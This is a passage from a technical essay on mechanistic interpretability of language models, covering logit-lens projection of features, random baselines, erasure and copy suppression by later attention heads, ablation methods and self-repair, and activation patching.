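Arad and colleagues generated short continuations of 50 neutral openings, such as "The news mentioned", and counted how many words from the feature's token list appeared in each. Across all features, the average was 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. Depth alone didn't explain the gain, because features from the later layers averaged about 0.8, and selecting among them by output score also raised the average to between 1.1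 and 1.4. The test is partly circular because both the output score and the measure of success count words from the same list.

A fairer test uses AxBench, a benchmark in which a separate language model scores steered text from 0 to 2 based on whether it expresses a given concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. AxBench reported that sparse autoencoder features were poor for steering, scoring 0.19 and 0.14 at two layers of Gemma-2 9B. Arad and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.47 by using only features with an output score of at least 0.1, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement. But their rerun without selection scored 0.29 and 0.39, so selection improved the results by about 90% at the earlier layer and 20% at the later one. The filter also excludes concepts whose features fall below the threshold, so the remaining concepts may be easier. Asking for the concept in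 the prompt scored 1.07.

A later paper, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), also found that methods that pick the features whose activations correlate best with the desired behaviour don't reliably find the best ones for steering.

### Lists that look meaningful by chance

Some readable lists may describe neither the input nor the output. Geva and colleagues checked for this by projecting ten random vectors with the same mean and spread of entries as the real ones. Annotators matched 16% of the top tokens to a concept for random vectors in GPT-2, compared with 37% for real vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 22.7% and 55.1%. The difference was proportionally larger for concepts based on meaning, which accounted for 4% of the tokens for random vectors in GPT-2 and 24.9% for real ones. A list with a clear topic is therefore better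 evidence than one whose tokens only look alike.

Random directions can do this because words with similar uses tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, so a direction that happens to lie near one row also gives high scores to similar words. Tokens whose rows have unusually large norms also get large scores, positive or negative, from many directions. Real vectors also favour certain tokens. In a larger GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found groups of neurons across all the layers that promote common words, and others in the upper layers that promote rare ones.

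A top-20 list also doesn't show how small its scores are. If the scores of 50,000 tokens followed a bell curve, the highest would still be about four standard deviations above the average, and the twentieth about 3.4. Readers are good at finding themes in short lists, and Geva and colleagues had their annotators count a pattern if at least four of 30 tokens were related.

Other measures of interpretability also need random baselines. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied a standard benchmark to models with random weights. In one test, small classifiers used a few of a model's features to recognise properties of text such as sentiment. They reached 80% accuracy with an untrained Gemma-2 2B and 85% with autoencoder features from the trained model.

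The simplest check on a token list is to project several hundred random vectors of the same length as the feature's vector. If their top tokens score as highly as the feature's, the list is probably noise. This check won't identify tokens that rank highly for most real features in a layer, so it helps to project other features from that layer too.

The lowest-scoring tokens can also help show what a feature does. They usually form no pattern, so the exceptions are informative. One feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small seems to track gender generally, though its high-scoring boys' names might lead someone to think it promotes those names. "Mr" also scores highly, the lowest-scoring tokens are mostly words associated with women, and the feature often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his".

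A list that passes all these checks has a real connection with its words, but they could still be words that the feature detects.

### What the words on a list have in common

Related words on a list are not independent evidence. The five spellings of "primary" probably have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, so if the feature's vector aligns with what those rows share, that alone could put all five on the list.

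He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, developed a way to identify such shared parts. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, which rewrites each row as the average row, μ, plus a few shared "readout features", dᵢ. The score that token t gets from a vector h then splits into

uₜ · h = μ · h + Σ zₜ,ᵢ (dᵢ · h) + remainder

where zₜ,ᵢ is the amount of readout feature i in the token's row. The first term is the same for every token and doesn't affect the ranking.

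He et al. applied this to the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a" in Qwen3.5-2B. The logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The readout features accounted for 20.43 points of this difference, with a remainder of −0.06, and the largest contributors concerned software defects. The score for "bug" can't distinguish the software sense from the insect sense, because both share one row of the unembedding matrix, but the readout features can.

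The same readout feature can also contribute most to the scores of different words. He et al. asked Qwen3.5-9B, in Chinese, for the capital of the UK. They read one of its internal states with two corrected versions of the logit lens, one fitted to English text and the other to Chinese. The English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London, but the same readout feature contributed most to both scores. The language of a token list is therefore weak evidence about the language a model is "thinking" in.

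The decomposition isn't exact. Across six models, it got the sign right and the size within 50% for 72% to 81% of the score differences tested. Retraining the autoencoder can also change how the same score is divided. He and colleagues used the decomposition on internal states, but the algebra works equally well for a fixed direction. It could show whether twenty listed words depend on one readout feature or several, but not whether the feature being studied detects or promotes those words.

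### Where direct projection works well

Direct projection needs no text, so it also works for features that no available dataset activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B this way takes about 140 times less computation than searching even a small sample of text for activating examples.

Direct projection also often gives the right answer in late layers, where little computation remains. In a twelve-layer model, *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often the logit lens ranked the correct next token first. The rate was 3% after the first layer, 17% after the eighth and 34% after the eleventh, compared with 39% for the model's final output.

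Projected lists can also help people choose useful interventions. Geva and colleagues looked for GPT-2 neurons whose lists included words such as "safe" and "thank", and picked ten by hand in under five minutes. Turning these neurons up reduced toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8% on prompts designed to provoke them, but also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Turning up ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity rating reduced the figure only to 52.7%.

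Some features can't be described naturally by a list of words, whatever layer they are in. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track a token's position in the text. Lincroft and colleagues similarly warn that information the model uses may never appear among the logit lens's top tokens.

For an early feature, a coherent token list is often a good first guess about what activates it. Computing an output score can check whether the list also predicts the feature's output, which took Arad and colleagues about six seconds per feature on a single GPU. At that rate, scoring every feature in the autoencoders they used for Gemma-2 2B would take about a month.

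## A layer-0 head whose output is later erased

In the three-token example, a later block erased most of what an early component wrote. Janiak and colleagues traced a real case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. The model has a 512-dimensional residual stream and eight attention heads per layer. Layer numbers start at zero, so the head they studied, L0H2, is head 2 of the first layer.

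Elhage and colleagues had already suspected that some components free up space in the residual stream by clearing what earlier ones wrote, since a model has many more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions. Janiak and colleagues call this erasure. One component writes a vector, later components use it, and then another component reads it and writes its negative.

### How much of the head's output survives

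To follow a component's output b through the model, they compare it with the stream a at each later point, using what they call the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²

Suppose a head writes b = (2, 0) and other components have added 5 to the second coordinate, so the stream is (2, 5). The stream's dot product with b, divided by b's dot product with itself, is 4/4 = 1, so all of b is still present. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 6) and the ratio falls to 0.4/4 = 0.1.

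Janiak and colleagues calculated this ratio for every component on 300 random samples of the model's training text. For L0H2 the median was close to 0 before the head wrote anything and about 1 just afterwards. It stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of that output. The amount varied a good deal, and at least a quarter of the time they subtracted more than L0H2 had written.

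Most of the erasure is a response to L0H2's output, rather than a fixed vector that the erasing heads write on every text and that happens to oppose L0H2. Janiak and colleagues tested this by subtracting L0H2's output from the erasing heads' value input, which determines what a head copies from the positions it attends to. They left everything else alone, including the input that determines where the heads attend. The ratio after layer-2 attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12.

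Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, require this causal link in their definition of erasure, so they wouldn't count a case where a third component caused both the write and its opposite. L0H2 meets this requirement. In the modified run the ratio also fell somewhat after layer 2, which suggests that later components do some erasing too.

### What this does to direct logit attribution

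To see how erasure affects direct logit attribution (DLA), Janiak and colleagues measured L0H2's direct contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples. They also measured the contribution from the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70 and a best-fit slope of −0.61, so the erasing heads offset, on average, about 0.61 of every logit that L0H2 appeared to add to the difference.

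The slope is smaller than one might expect from the 90.7%, perhaps because the erasing heads don't write an exact negative of the layer-0 head's output, and the mismatch matters more for some pairs of words than for others. The cancellation would be hard to spot in an ordinary table of DLA shares, because the correlation is only about −0.16 when the whole output of the erasing heads is counted, since these heads also have other functions.

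*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that cancellation can reverse the sign of a component's apparent contribution. This could happen in GELU-4L if the erasing heads remove more than L0H2 wrote.

### "Bottom" or "top"

Janiak and colleagues then tried to build prompts on which DLA would be misleading. They chose four tokens whose rows in the unembedding matrix consistently line up with L0H2's output: "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore used in Python code. For each token, they wrote a prompt that the model completes with that token.

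On one prompt, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model ranked "bottom" first, 1.07 logits ahead of "top", and L0H2 had a substantial DLA share in favour of "bottom". A plausible-sounding explanation is that the head responds to "either on the top" by predicting the opposite word.

They tested this explanation by replacing the head's input with its input from unrelated text of the same length, using 300 different texts. L0H2's share hardly changed. The head writes towards "bottom" about as strongly in text unrelated to cupboards, so it can't be using the prompt to choose the word. The same was true on the other three prompts. For comparison, they repeated the test on the head with the largest DLA share for each prompt, and its share changed a great deal.

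Projecting L0H2's output directly through the unembedding would have been just as misleading. The output varies so little that it is almost a fixed direction, and its token list would rank "bottom" highly.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these four predictions. The swapped inputs alone don't establish this. A head that added half a logit to "bottom" on every text would still raise the logit for "bottom" by that amount here. The finding that layer 2 removes most of L0H2's output is a stronger reason to discount the head's DLA share. Both halves of the cupboard experiment also measured DLA shares rather than changes in the model's actual logits.

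DLA's arithmetic is correct, since the final sum includes both L0H2's output and the negative terms from the layer-2 heads. The mistake is to treat L0H2's share alone as a measure of the head's role.

L0H2 could still be useful despite this result, because its output is in the residual stream throughout layer 1, where other components can read it. Its purpose is unclear, but it resembles heads that record a token's position in the text, which later heads could use to decide where to attend. Janiak and colleagues didn't identify any component that uses its output, so for L0H2 the middle step of their definition remains an assumption. The projection ratio would also fall if the model had moved the information into another direction rather than discarding it.

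The study covers one head in one small model. It uses L0H2 because that head gave the most interesting results, and it uses tokens chosen because they aligned with the head's output. This is enough to show that DLA can mislead in this way, but not how often it does.

### Erasure in larger models

The clearest large-scale case of later erasure comes from Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. At a small number of tokens, one or two early blocks write extreme values, which can be thousands of times larger than normal, into a few coordinates of the residual stream. These values persist through the middle of the model until one or more late blocks write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 adds the extreme values and blocks 70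 and 72 remove them.

The middle layers use these values in the meantime. After normalisation, the values give the affected tokens nearly the same vector in every text, and many heads attend heavily to those tokens. Directly projecting what block 14 wrote there could produce very large scores, but the last few blocks would cancel nearly all of them.

Erasure may also happen more generally. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream it was added to. The earliest layers mostly reinforced the stream, but the rest of the first half tended to write against it. This switched abruptly around the middle, and later layers reinforced the stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the same switch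 to compare other models.

This measure is crude, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. It compares a layer's output with the whole residual stream, so it doesn't identify which component's output the layer is removing, and it misses anything new that the layer writes while erasing.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) seems to find the opposite pattern. It compares the directions each neuron detects with the direction it writes, using the weights of twelve models. Early and middle layers had more neurons that reinforce what they detect, and later layers tended towards neurons that reduce it. But the method covers only MLP neurons, and only the directions each neuron detects. Attention did the erasing in GELU-4L, and heads in a larger model could likewise oppose the residual stream in a layer where most neurons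 reinforce it.

Vectors written in early layers generally seem to keep little of their direction. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the output step, while one written in the last third keeps up to eight tenths. Much of this loss may be rotation rather than erasure. A linear map of the stream, the same for every text, accounted for about three quarters of what a typical layer added, and most of that map's effect was a rotation, which preserves the information in a vector. The distinction makes little difference to someone reading a token list, because in either case the vector that reaches the unembedding matrix is not the one they projected.

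### Copy suppression

Some later components suppress a predicted word rather than one component's output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies such a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components promote "love", because words often repeat within a text. The layer-10 head reads this prediction from the residual stream, attends to the word's earlier occurrence, and lowers the word's logit. This makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

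They checked this account against the head's weights and its behaviour on ordinary text. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token made it one of the ten the head suppressed most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping only its suppression of tokens that it attended to and that the model was already predicting strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities.

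Most of this head's effect on prediction error is direct, so DLA describes the head itself fairly well. DLA is misleading for the components this head responds to. The DLA share of a head that promotes "love" includes the full boost to "love", even though that boost also triggers the suppression.

L0H2 promoted the same words whatever the text, but a copying head promotes whichever word it finds in the prompt. If you replaced the copying head's input with unrelated text, its DLA share would change, as you would expect of a head that really contributes. The cupboard test therefore wouldn't reveal that a later head was cancelling part of its output.

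McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models. Rushing and Nanda found related behaviour in single neurons. In Pythia-160M, some neurons in the last MLP layer lowered the score of the word that an attention head had just promoted, and they lowered it less when the head's output was replaced with its output from other text.

Suppression also seems to develop later in training than copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name only 32% of the time. A group of heads was copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress that name was giving less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention.

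They then copied the suppressing head's final weights into the early model, and did the same for two larger Pythia models. This change alone recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement the models eventually made in favouring the right name. Every other component's weights stayed the same, so projecting those weights directly would have given the same token lists before and after.

### Checking for erasure

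Janiak and colleagues recommend testing DLA on varied prompts, especially ones with different correct answers. L0H2 always pushes towards "bottom", which raises its DLA score when "bottom" is right and lowers it when "top" is right, so the effect should largely cancel in the average. Averaging doesn't help in a case like copy suppression, because a copying head can favour the right word on every prompt and still lose part of its effect each time.

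They also recommend using activation patching alongside DLA to capture indirect effects. The projection ratio is a quicker first check because it needs only an ordinary run of the model. A ratio close to 0 at the last layer is a good reason to distrust a component's DLA share. A ratio close to 1 is less informative, because later layers can leave a vector in place and still use it to promote other words.

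## What ablation shows about early components

Unlike a direct projection, ablation measures a component's total effect, because everything after the component runs again without its output. But something has to replace the removed output, and the result depends heavily on the replacement.

### Three ways to remove a component

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. The result shows how the model behaves when the component adds nothing to the residual stream.

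Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts. This preserves the average output, so any drop in the model's performance comes from removing the output's variation between texts.

In resample ablation, researchers run the model on an unrelated text, record the component's output, and insert it into the original run. This shows what happens when the component responds to the wrong text. A single replacement gives a noisy estimate, so they average over several.

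*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts. They can therefore miss the effect of a component such as L0H2, the layer-0 head whose output later heads erase, because it writes nearly the same vector on every text. Zero ablation would remove that vector, but mean or resample ablation would replace it with almost the same one, and would show little effect even if all of layer 1 depended on it.

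All three methods can put the model into a state that never occurs on ordinary text. If a component always writes a large output, replacing it with zero can send a strong and unusual signal to later layers, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns. A mean can be just as unusual. If a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, its mean might be 5, a value it never takes. A resampled output does occur on real text, but it can conflict with the rest of the stream, which was computed from the original text. No replacement is safest in every case. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than means.

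Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways that ablation does damage. "Deletion" removes information about the input, and "spoofing" inserts a replacement that misleads later layers. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes the same information, so they search for the constant vector that does the least harm and attribute any further damage from other methods to spoofing.

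"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. It tests this on every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must pick the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as setting the output to zero, 18% as much as resampling it from another prompt, and 33% as much as using its mean. Most of the damage that those three methods attribute to a typical component therefore came from the replacement value. However, the best constant is fitted to the task, so it can preserve information that the task's prompts have in common.

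Replacing an activation can also do more than remove a signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one, so that 2 is neutral. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives later layers a stronger sign of falsehood than the false statement does. Setting it to 0 on the false statement strengthens a signal that was already correct.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put this on a scale:

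dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement, m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the opposite statement's activation. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose in zero or mean ablation. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Mean ablation usually gives an average dose near 0, but the dose can be very large for pairs of statements with similar activations.

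Zero is a more natural replacement value for a sparse autoencoder feature, since the feature is inactive on nearly every token. But removing a "Manhattan" feature just after the model has processed "Manhattan" creates an odd state, because the rest of the residual stream still represents the word.

### Removing features that respond to one word

Such features are a good test of direct projection because there is little doubt about what activates them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, which covers 3.9 million features from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Gemma-3 1B, Llama-3.1 8B and an 8B DeepSeek-R1.

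A feature counted as "single-token" if its second-highest activation was at least 30% below its highest, at least 60% of the 20 tokens that activated it most were forms of the same word, and that word was complete rather than a fragment. GPT-2 small had 364 such features out of about 295,000, for words such as "Manhattan", "triangle" and "sovereign", and 91% of them were in layer 0. In the Gemma models, such features were spread over many more layers.

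Direct projection did very well at labeling the inputs these features respond to. In 89% of cases, the top projected token was the one that activated the feature most, compared with 12% for other features. The vectors the features write also resemble the embeddings of their words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67.

The directions that features write change sharply after layer 0. Cho and colleagues compared the 50 main feature directions of each layer with those of the next, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (spanning the same subspace). In GPT-2 small, the score was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 between later layers. Two random sets of 50 directions in a 768-dimensional space would score about 0.22, so the main directions of layers 0 and 1 overlap only slightly more than chance. In Gemma-2 2B, the score started at 0.23 and averaged only about 0.5 in the later layers.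 These scores compare autoencoders rather than tracking a vector through the model, but they give little reason to expect layer-0 directions to reach the output unchanged.

For the ablations, Cho and colleagues selected features by how closely their vectors matched a single token's embedding. They ran each model on 4,096 passages of web text, subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active, and measured the change in the logit of its matching token. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, removing these single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing random features of similar strength.

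A statistically significant effect can be large or small. The table gives average results for the first and last quarters of the layers in two models, each with two sets of autoencoders. GemmaScope is Google's set, and BatchTopK refers to one from independent researchers.

| Model and autoencoders | Change in the token's logit, early layers | Change in the token's logit, late layers | Downstream disruption, early layers | Downstream disruption, late layers |
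|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma-2 2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma-3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma-3 1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |

In Gemma-2 2B, late ablations did 13 to 30 times as much damage to the token's logit as early ones, but early ablations caused 7 to 16 times as much downstream disruption as late ones. Across both models, the ratio for downstream disruption ranged from 4 to 16.

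The logit results are a fair but narrow test of the token list. Cho and colleagues measure the logit at the position where the feature fires. Just after "Manhattan", the model is predicting the next word, so the test measures how much the feature increases the model's tendency to write "Manhattan" again. An early feature could have little effect on that tendency and still strongly affect the prediction of the correct next word, or a prediction several sentences later.

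The disruption results need more caution. Cho and colleagues measured disruption by using the logit lens to check how the reading for the token changed at later layers. Removing a vector that points towards "Manhattan" will lower the next layer's reading for "Manhattan" even if no component used the vector. The figures are also totals over the later layers, and an early layer in these models has more than twenty layers after it, while a late one has about three. That alone could explain much of the difference in disruption between early and late layers.

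A correct label for an early feature can reveal little about the feature's effect. In Gemma-2 2B, an early feature can have its own word at the top of its token list and strongly affect the intermediate states, yet change that word's final logit by only about a hundredth. Checking only that logit would make the feature seem unimportant.

The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing single-token features from layer 1 lowered their tokens' logits by an average of 1.83, far more than removing them from the last few layers did. Some of this drop seems to come from removing any vector that resembles the token's embedding. At layer 1, removing the other features most similar to the embedding lowered the logit by about 1.3.

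The results also depend on which autoencoder is used. Two autoencoders for layer 22 of Gemma-2 2B both have a feature for the "al" in "et al." Removing the GemmaScope feature lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38, while removing the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72. The two autoencoders agreed fairly well on tokens from code and mathematics but much less on common function words.

One likely reason is that an autoencoder can split a word's representation across several features, so removing one leaves the others. With the autoencoders for Llama-3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1, the logit lens ranked the word about as highly after ablation as before in 96% to 98% of cases. With GemmaScope's features for the two Gemma-2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. These comparisons involve different language models as well as different autoencoders. But the two "al" features come from the same layer of the same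 model, so a feature's ablation effect depends partly on the autoencoder it comes from.

### When later layers make up for the loss

Later components can also change their outputs after an ablation, which hides some of its effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 32-layer Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They calculated each attention and MLP layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer by substituting its outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured how much the logit fell.

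For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the direct contribution suggests. One would expect it to do at least as much, because it removes that contribution and may also remove input that later layers use.

The relationship between the two measures changed with depth. Early layers had large ablation effects and almost no direct effect, so ranking layers by direct contribution would have missed some that the answer depended on. The last few layers affected the answer almost entirely directly. Layers in between often had a substantial direct effect, but when one was ablated, later layers compensated. For example, ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

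They measured the compensation by adding up the changes in the direct contributions of all later layers. In the middle of the model, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable for ablations of layer 23, where the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Attention compensated more when they ablated earlier layers. When they ablated layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit and now lowered it less.

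An ablation effect of zero can have two explanations. Suppose a component writes 1 towards the answer. If a later component cancels this by writing −1, the answer gets 0 with or without the first component. If the later component instead writes nothing normally and 1 when the first is missing, the answer gets 1 either way. In both cases the direct contribution is 1 and the ablation effect is 0, but the first component supplies the answer on an ordinary run only in the second case. Telling the cases apart requires comparing what the later component writes with and without the first.

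Rushing and Nanda extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text, in models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, from almost none to enough to raise the logit above its original value.

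Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the final vector, so removing it lowers the normalisation's divisor and scales up the remaining logits. If the divisor falls by 2%, one token's 10-logit lead over another grows by about 0.2.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat the figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values. The type of ablation also matters. Among the tokens where one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the normalisation divisor decreased on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

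MLP neurons accounted for some of the remaining self-repair. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least a tenth of an ablated head's contribution. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and many others made small changes that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has any single explanation.

Rushing and Nanda's formula isn't much help with early components, because it measures repair against a direct effect that early components often lack. Suppose an early head has no direct effect and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2. The formula gives −0.2, which looks like damage with no repair, even though later layers might have prevented a loss of 2 logits. Rushing and Nanda also informally observe that heads that record the previous token don't seem to be repaired. If that is right, ablation may be fairly trustworthy for these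 early heads.

### Whether the backup was already there

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into parts that add up almost exactly. They used the task of choosing between two names and ablated heads that copy the right one to the output:

loss in the output = direct contribution removed − release − backup − normalisation

"Release" is how much less than usual copy-suppression heads lower the predicted name's logit. "Backup" is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Backup accounted for 0.51 of this, release for 0.32 and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

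The effect of ablation changed with model size. After losing 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55, so it favoured the right name slightly more than before, while Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38 overall. On ordinary runs, copy-suppression heads had been subtracting about 1.1 logits in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model had much more suppression that ablation could reduce. Two heads that do the same job in different models could therefore have very different ablation effects.

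Other heads in Pythia-12B still partly compensated for ablation. In a test that removed 0.85 logits, the output fell by 0.58, but it fell by 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their original outputs.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is an opposing influence already present before the ablation. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons and measured how much 81 later directions helped or hurt the correct verdict. The effects of 68 directions followed roughly straight lines, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have shown no change at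 first and then a rise.

One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2 9B pushed against the correct verdict on ordinary runs. This effect shrank as the signal weakened, and when the signal was reversed strongly enough, the neuron pushed toward the correct verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their projected token lists included words for truth or falsehood. One Llama neuron's list of most suppressed tokens, for example, included "lie", "lies" and "lying". On ordinary runs, some of the directions they examined had no effect on the verdict, and others made the correct verdict less likely. Task-related words in a direction's projection may therefore not reliably indicate whether the direction helps with the task. The selection also means the proportion of opposing directions may not be typical. In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below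 Rushing and Nanda's estimate. This is perhaps because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector.

A component can also show no effect until another one is ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in GPT-2 small. The right name initially had a lead of 2.57 over the wrong one, and ablating the three main heads that supply it reduced that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations.

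Testing heads one at a time misses this redundancy. Suppose a main head contributes a, which is normally 1, and a backup head contributes 1 − a. On an ordinary run the backup contributes 0, so ablating it alone changes nothing, and it looks the same as a head unrelated to the task. Ablating the main head alone also leaves the total at 1, because the backup then contributes 1. Only ablating both removes the contribution.

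The same backup also varies linearly with *a*, so it fits Ahmad and colleagues' account. They tested ten heads from this circuit in GPT-2 small, and seven responded linearly, all seven in the opposing direction.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating each head twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the main heads, and ranking heads by how much their effect grows. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups. The method therefore depends on knowing which components to remove first, and for an early feature that is often unknown.

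### Necessary for this task, or for every task

A large ablation effect shows that the output depends on a component, but the component may do something that nearly every task requires. This is especially likely for early components, because much of the model's later computation uses what they write.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran ablations on five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They used two automatic methods to find the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each task, kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples, and set their outputs to zero. For most tasks, this hurt performance more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

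They then ablated the components they had found for one task and tested the model on another. With one of the methods, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. The sets of components overlapped heavily and shared many MLP blocks. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

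The results for individual neurons were different. Removing a task's own neurons damaged that task far more than removing another task's neurons. But only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example belonged to the set for the whole task. So a neuron's ablation effect can be specific to a task but explain little about how the model usually does that task.

Testing on other tasks can show whether a component has a general role, but not which information the model used. Suppose removing an early "Manhattan" feature makes a model fail to complete "Manhattan is in the city of". Later layers may have used information about which place the sentence is about, or only that it is about a place. The missing part of the word's representation may also have disrupted their processing. Ablation changes all of these at once, so separating them requires a replacement that changes one and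 keeps the rest, such as the feature activations from the same sentence about a different place.

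## Activation patching and the separation of direct from indirect paths

Activation patching is a controlled replacement of this kind, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment by Lincroft and colleagues. It changes only the information that differs between two chosen prompts, whereas ablation can remove everything a component contributes. A refinement called path patching passes the change on to only some later components, which separates a component's direct effect from its effects through later layers.

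### Patching between two prompts

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. You choose two similar prompts with different answers, run the model on one, and save its activations. You then run the model on the other prompt, overwriting one activation with its saved value, and see how the answer changes. Repeating this for many components shows which of them carry the difference between the prompts.

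The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that carry information about the landmark. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation finds components that carry information about the language. Neither experiment finds components that prepare the model to name a place, because a place name completes both prompts in each pair.

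The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a particular wrong answer's. It ignores anything that raises both equally. Researchers often express the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

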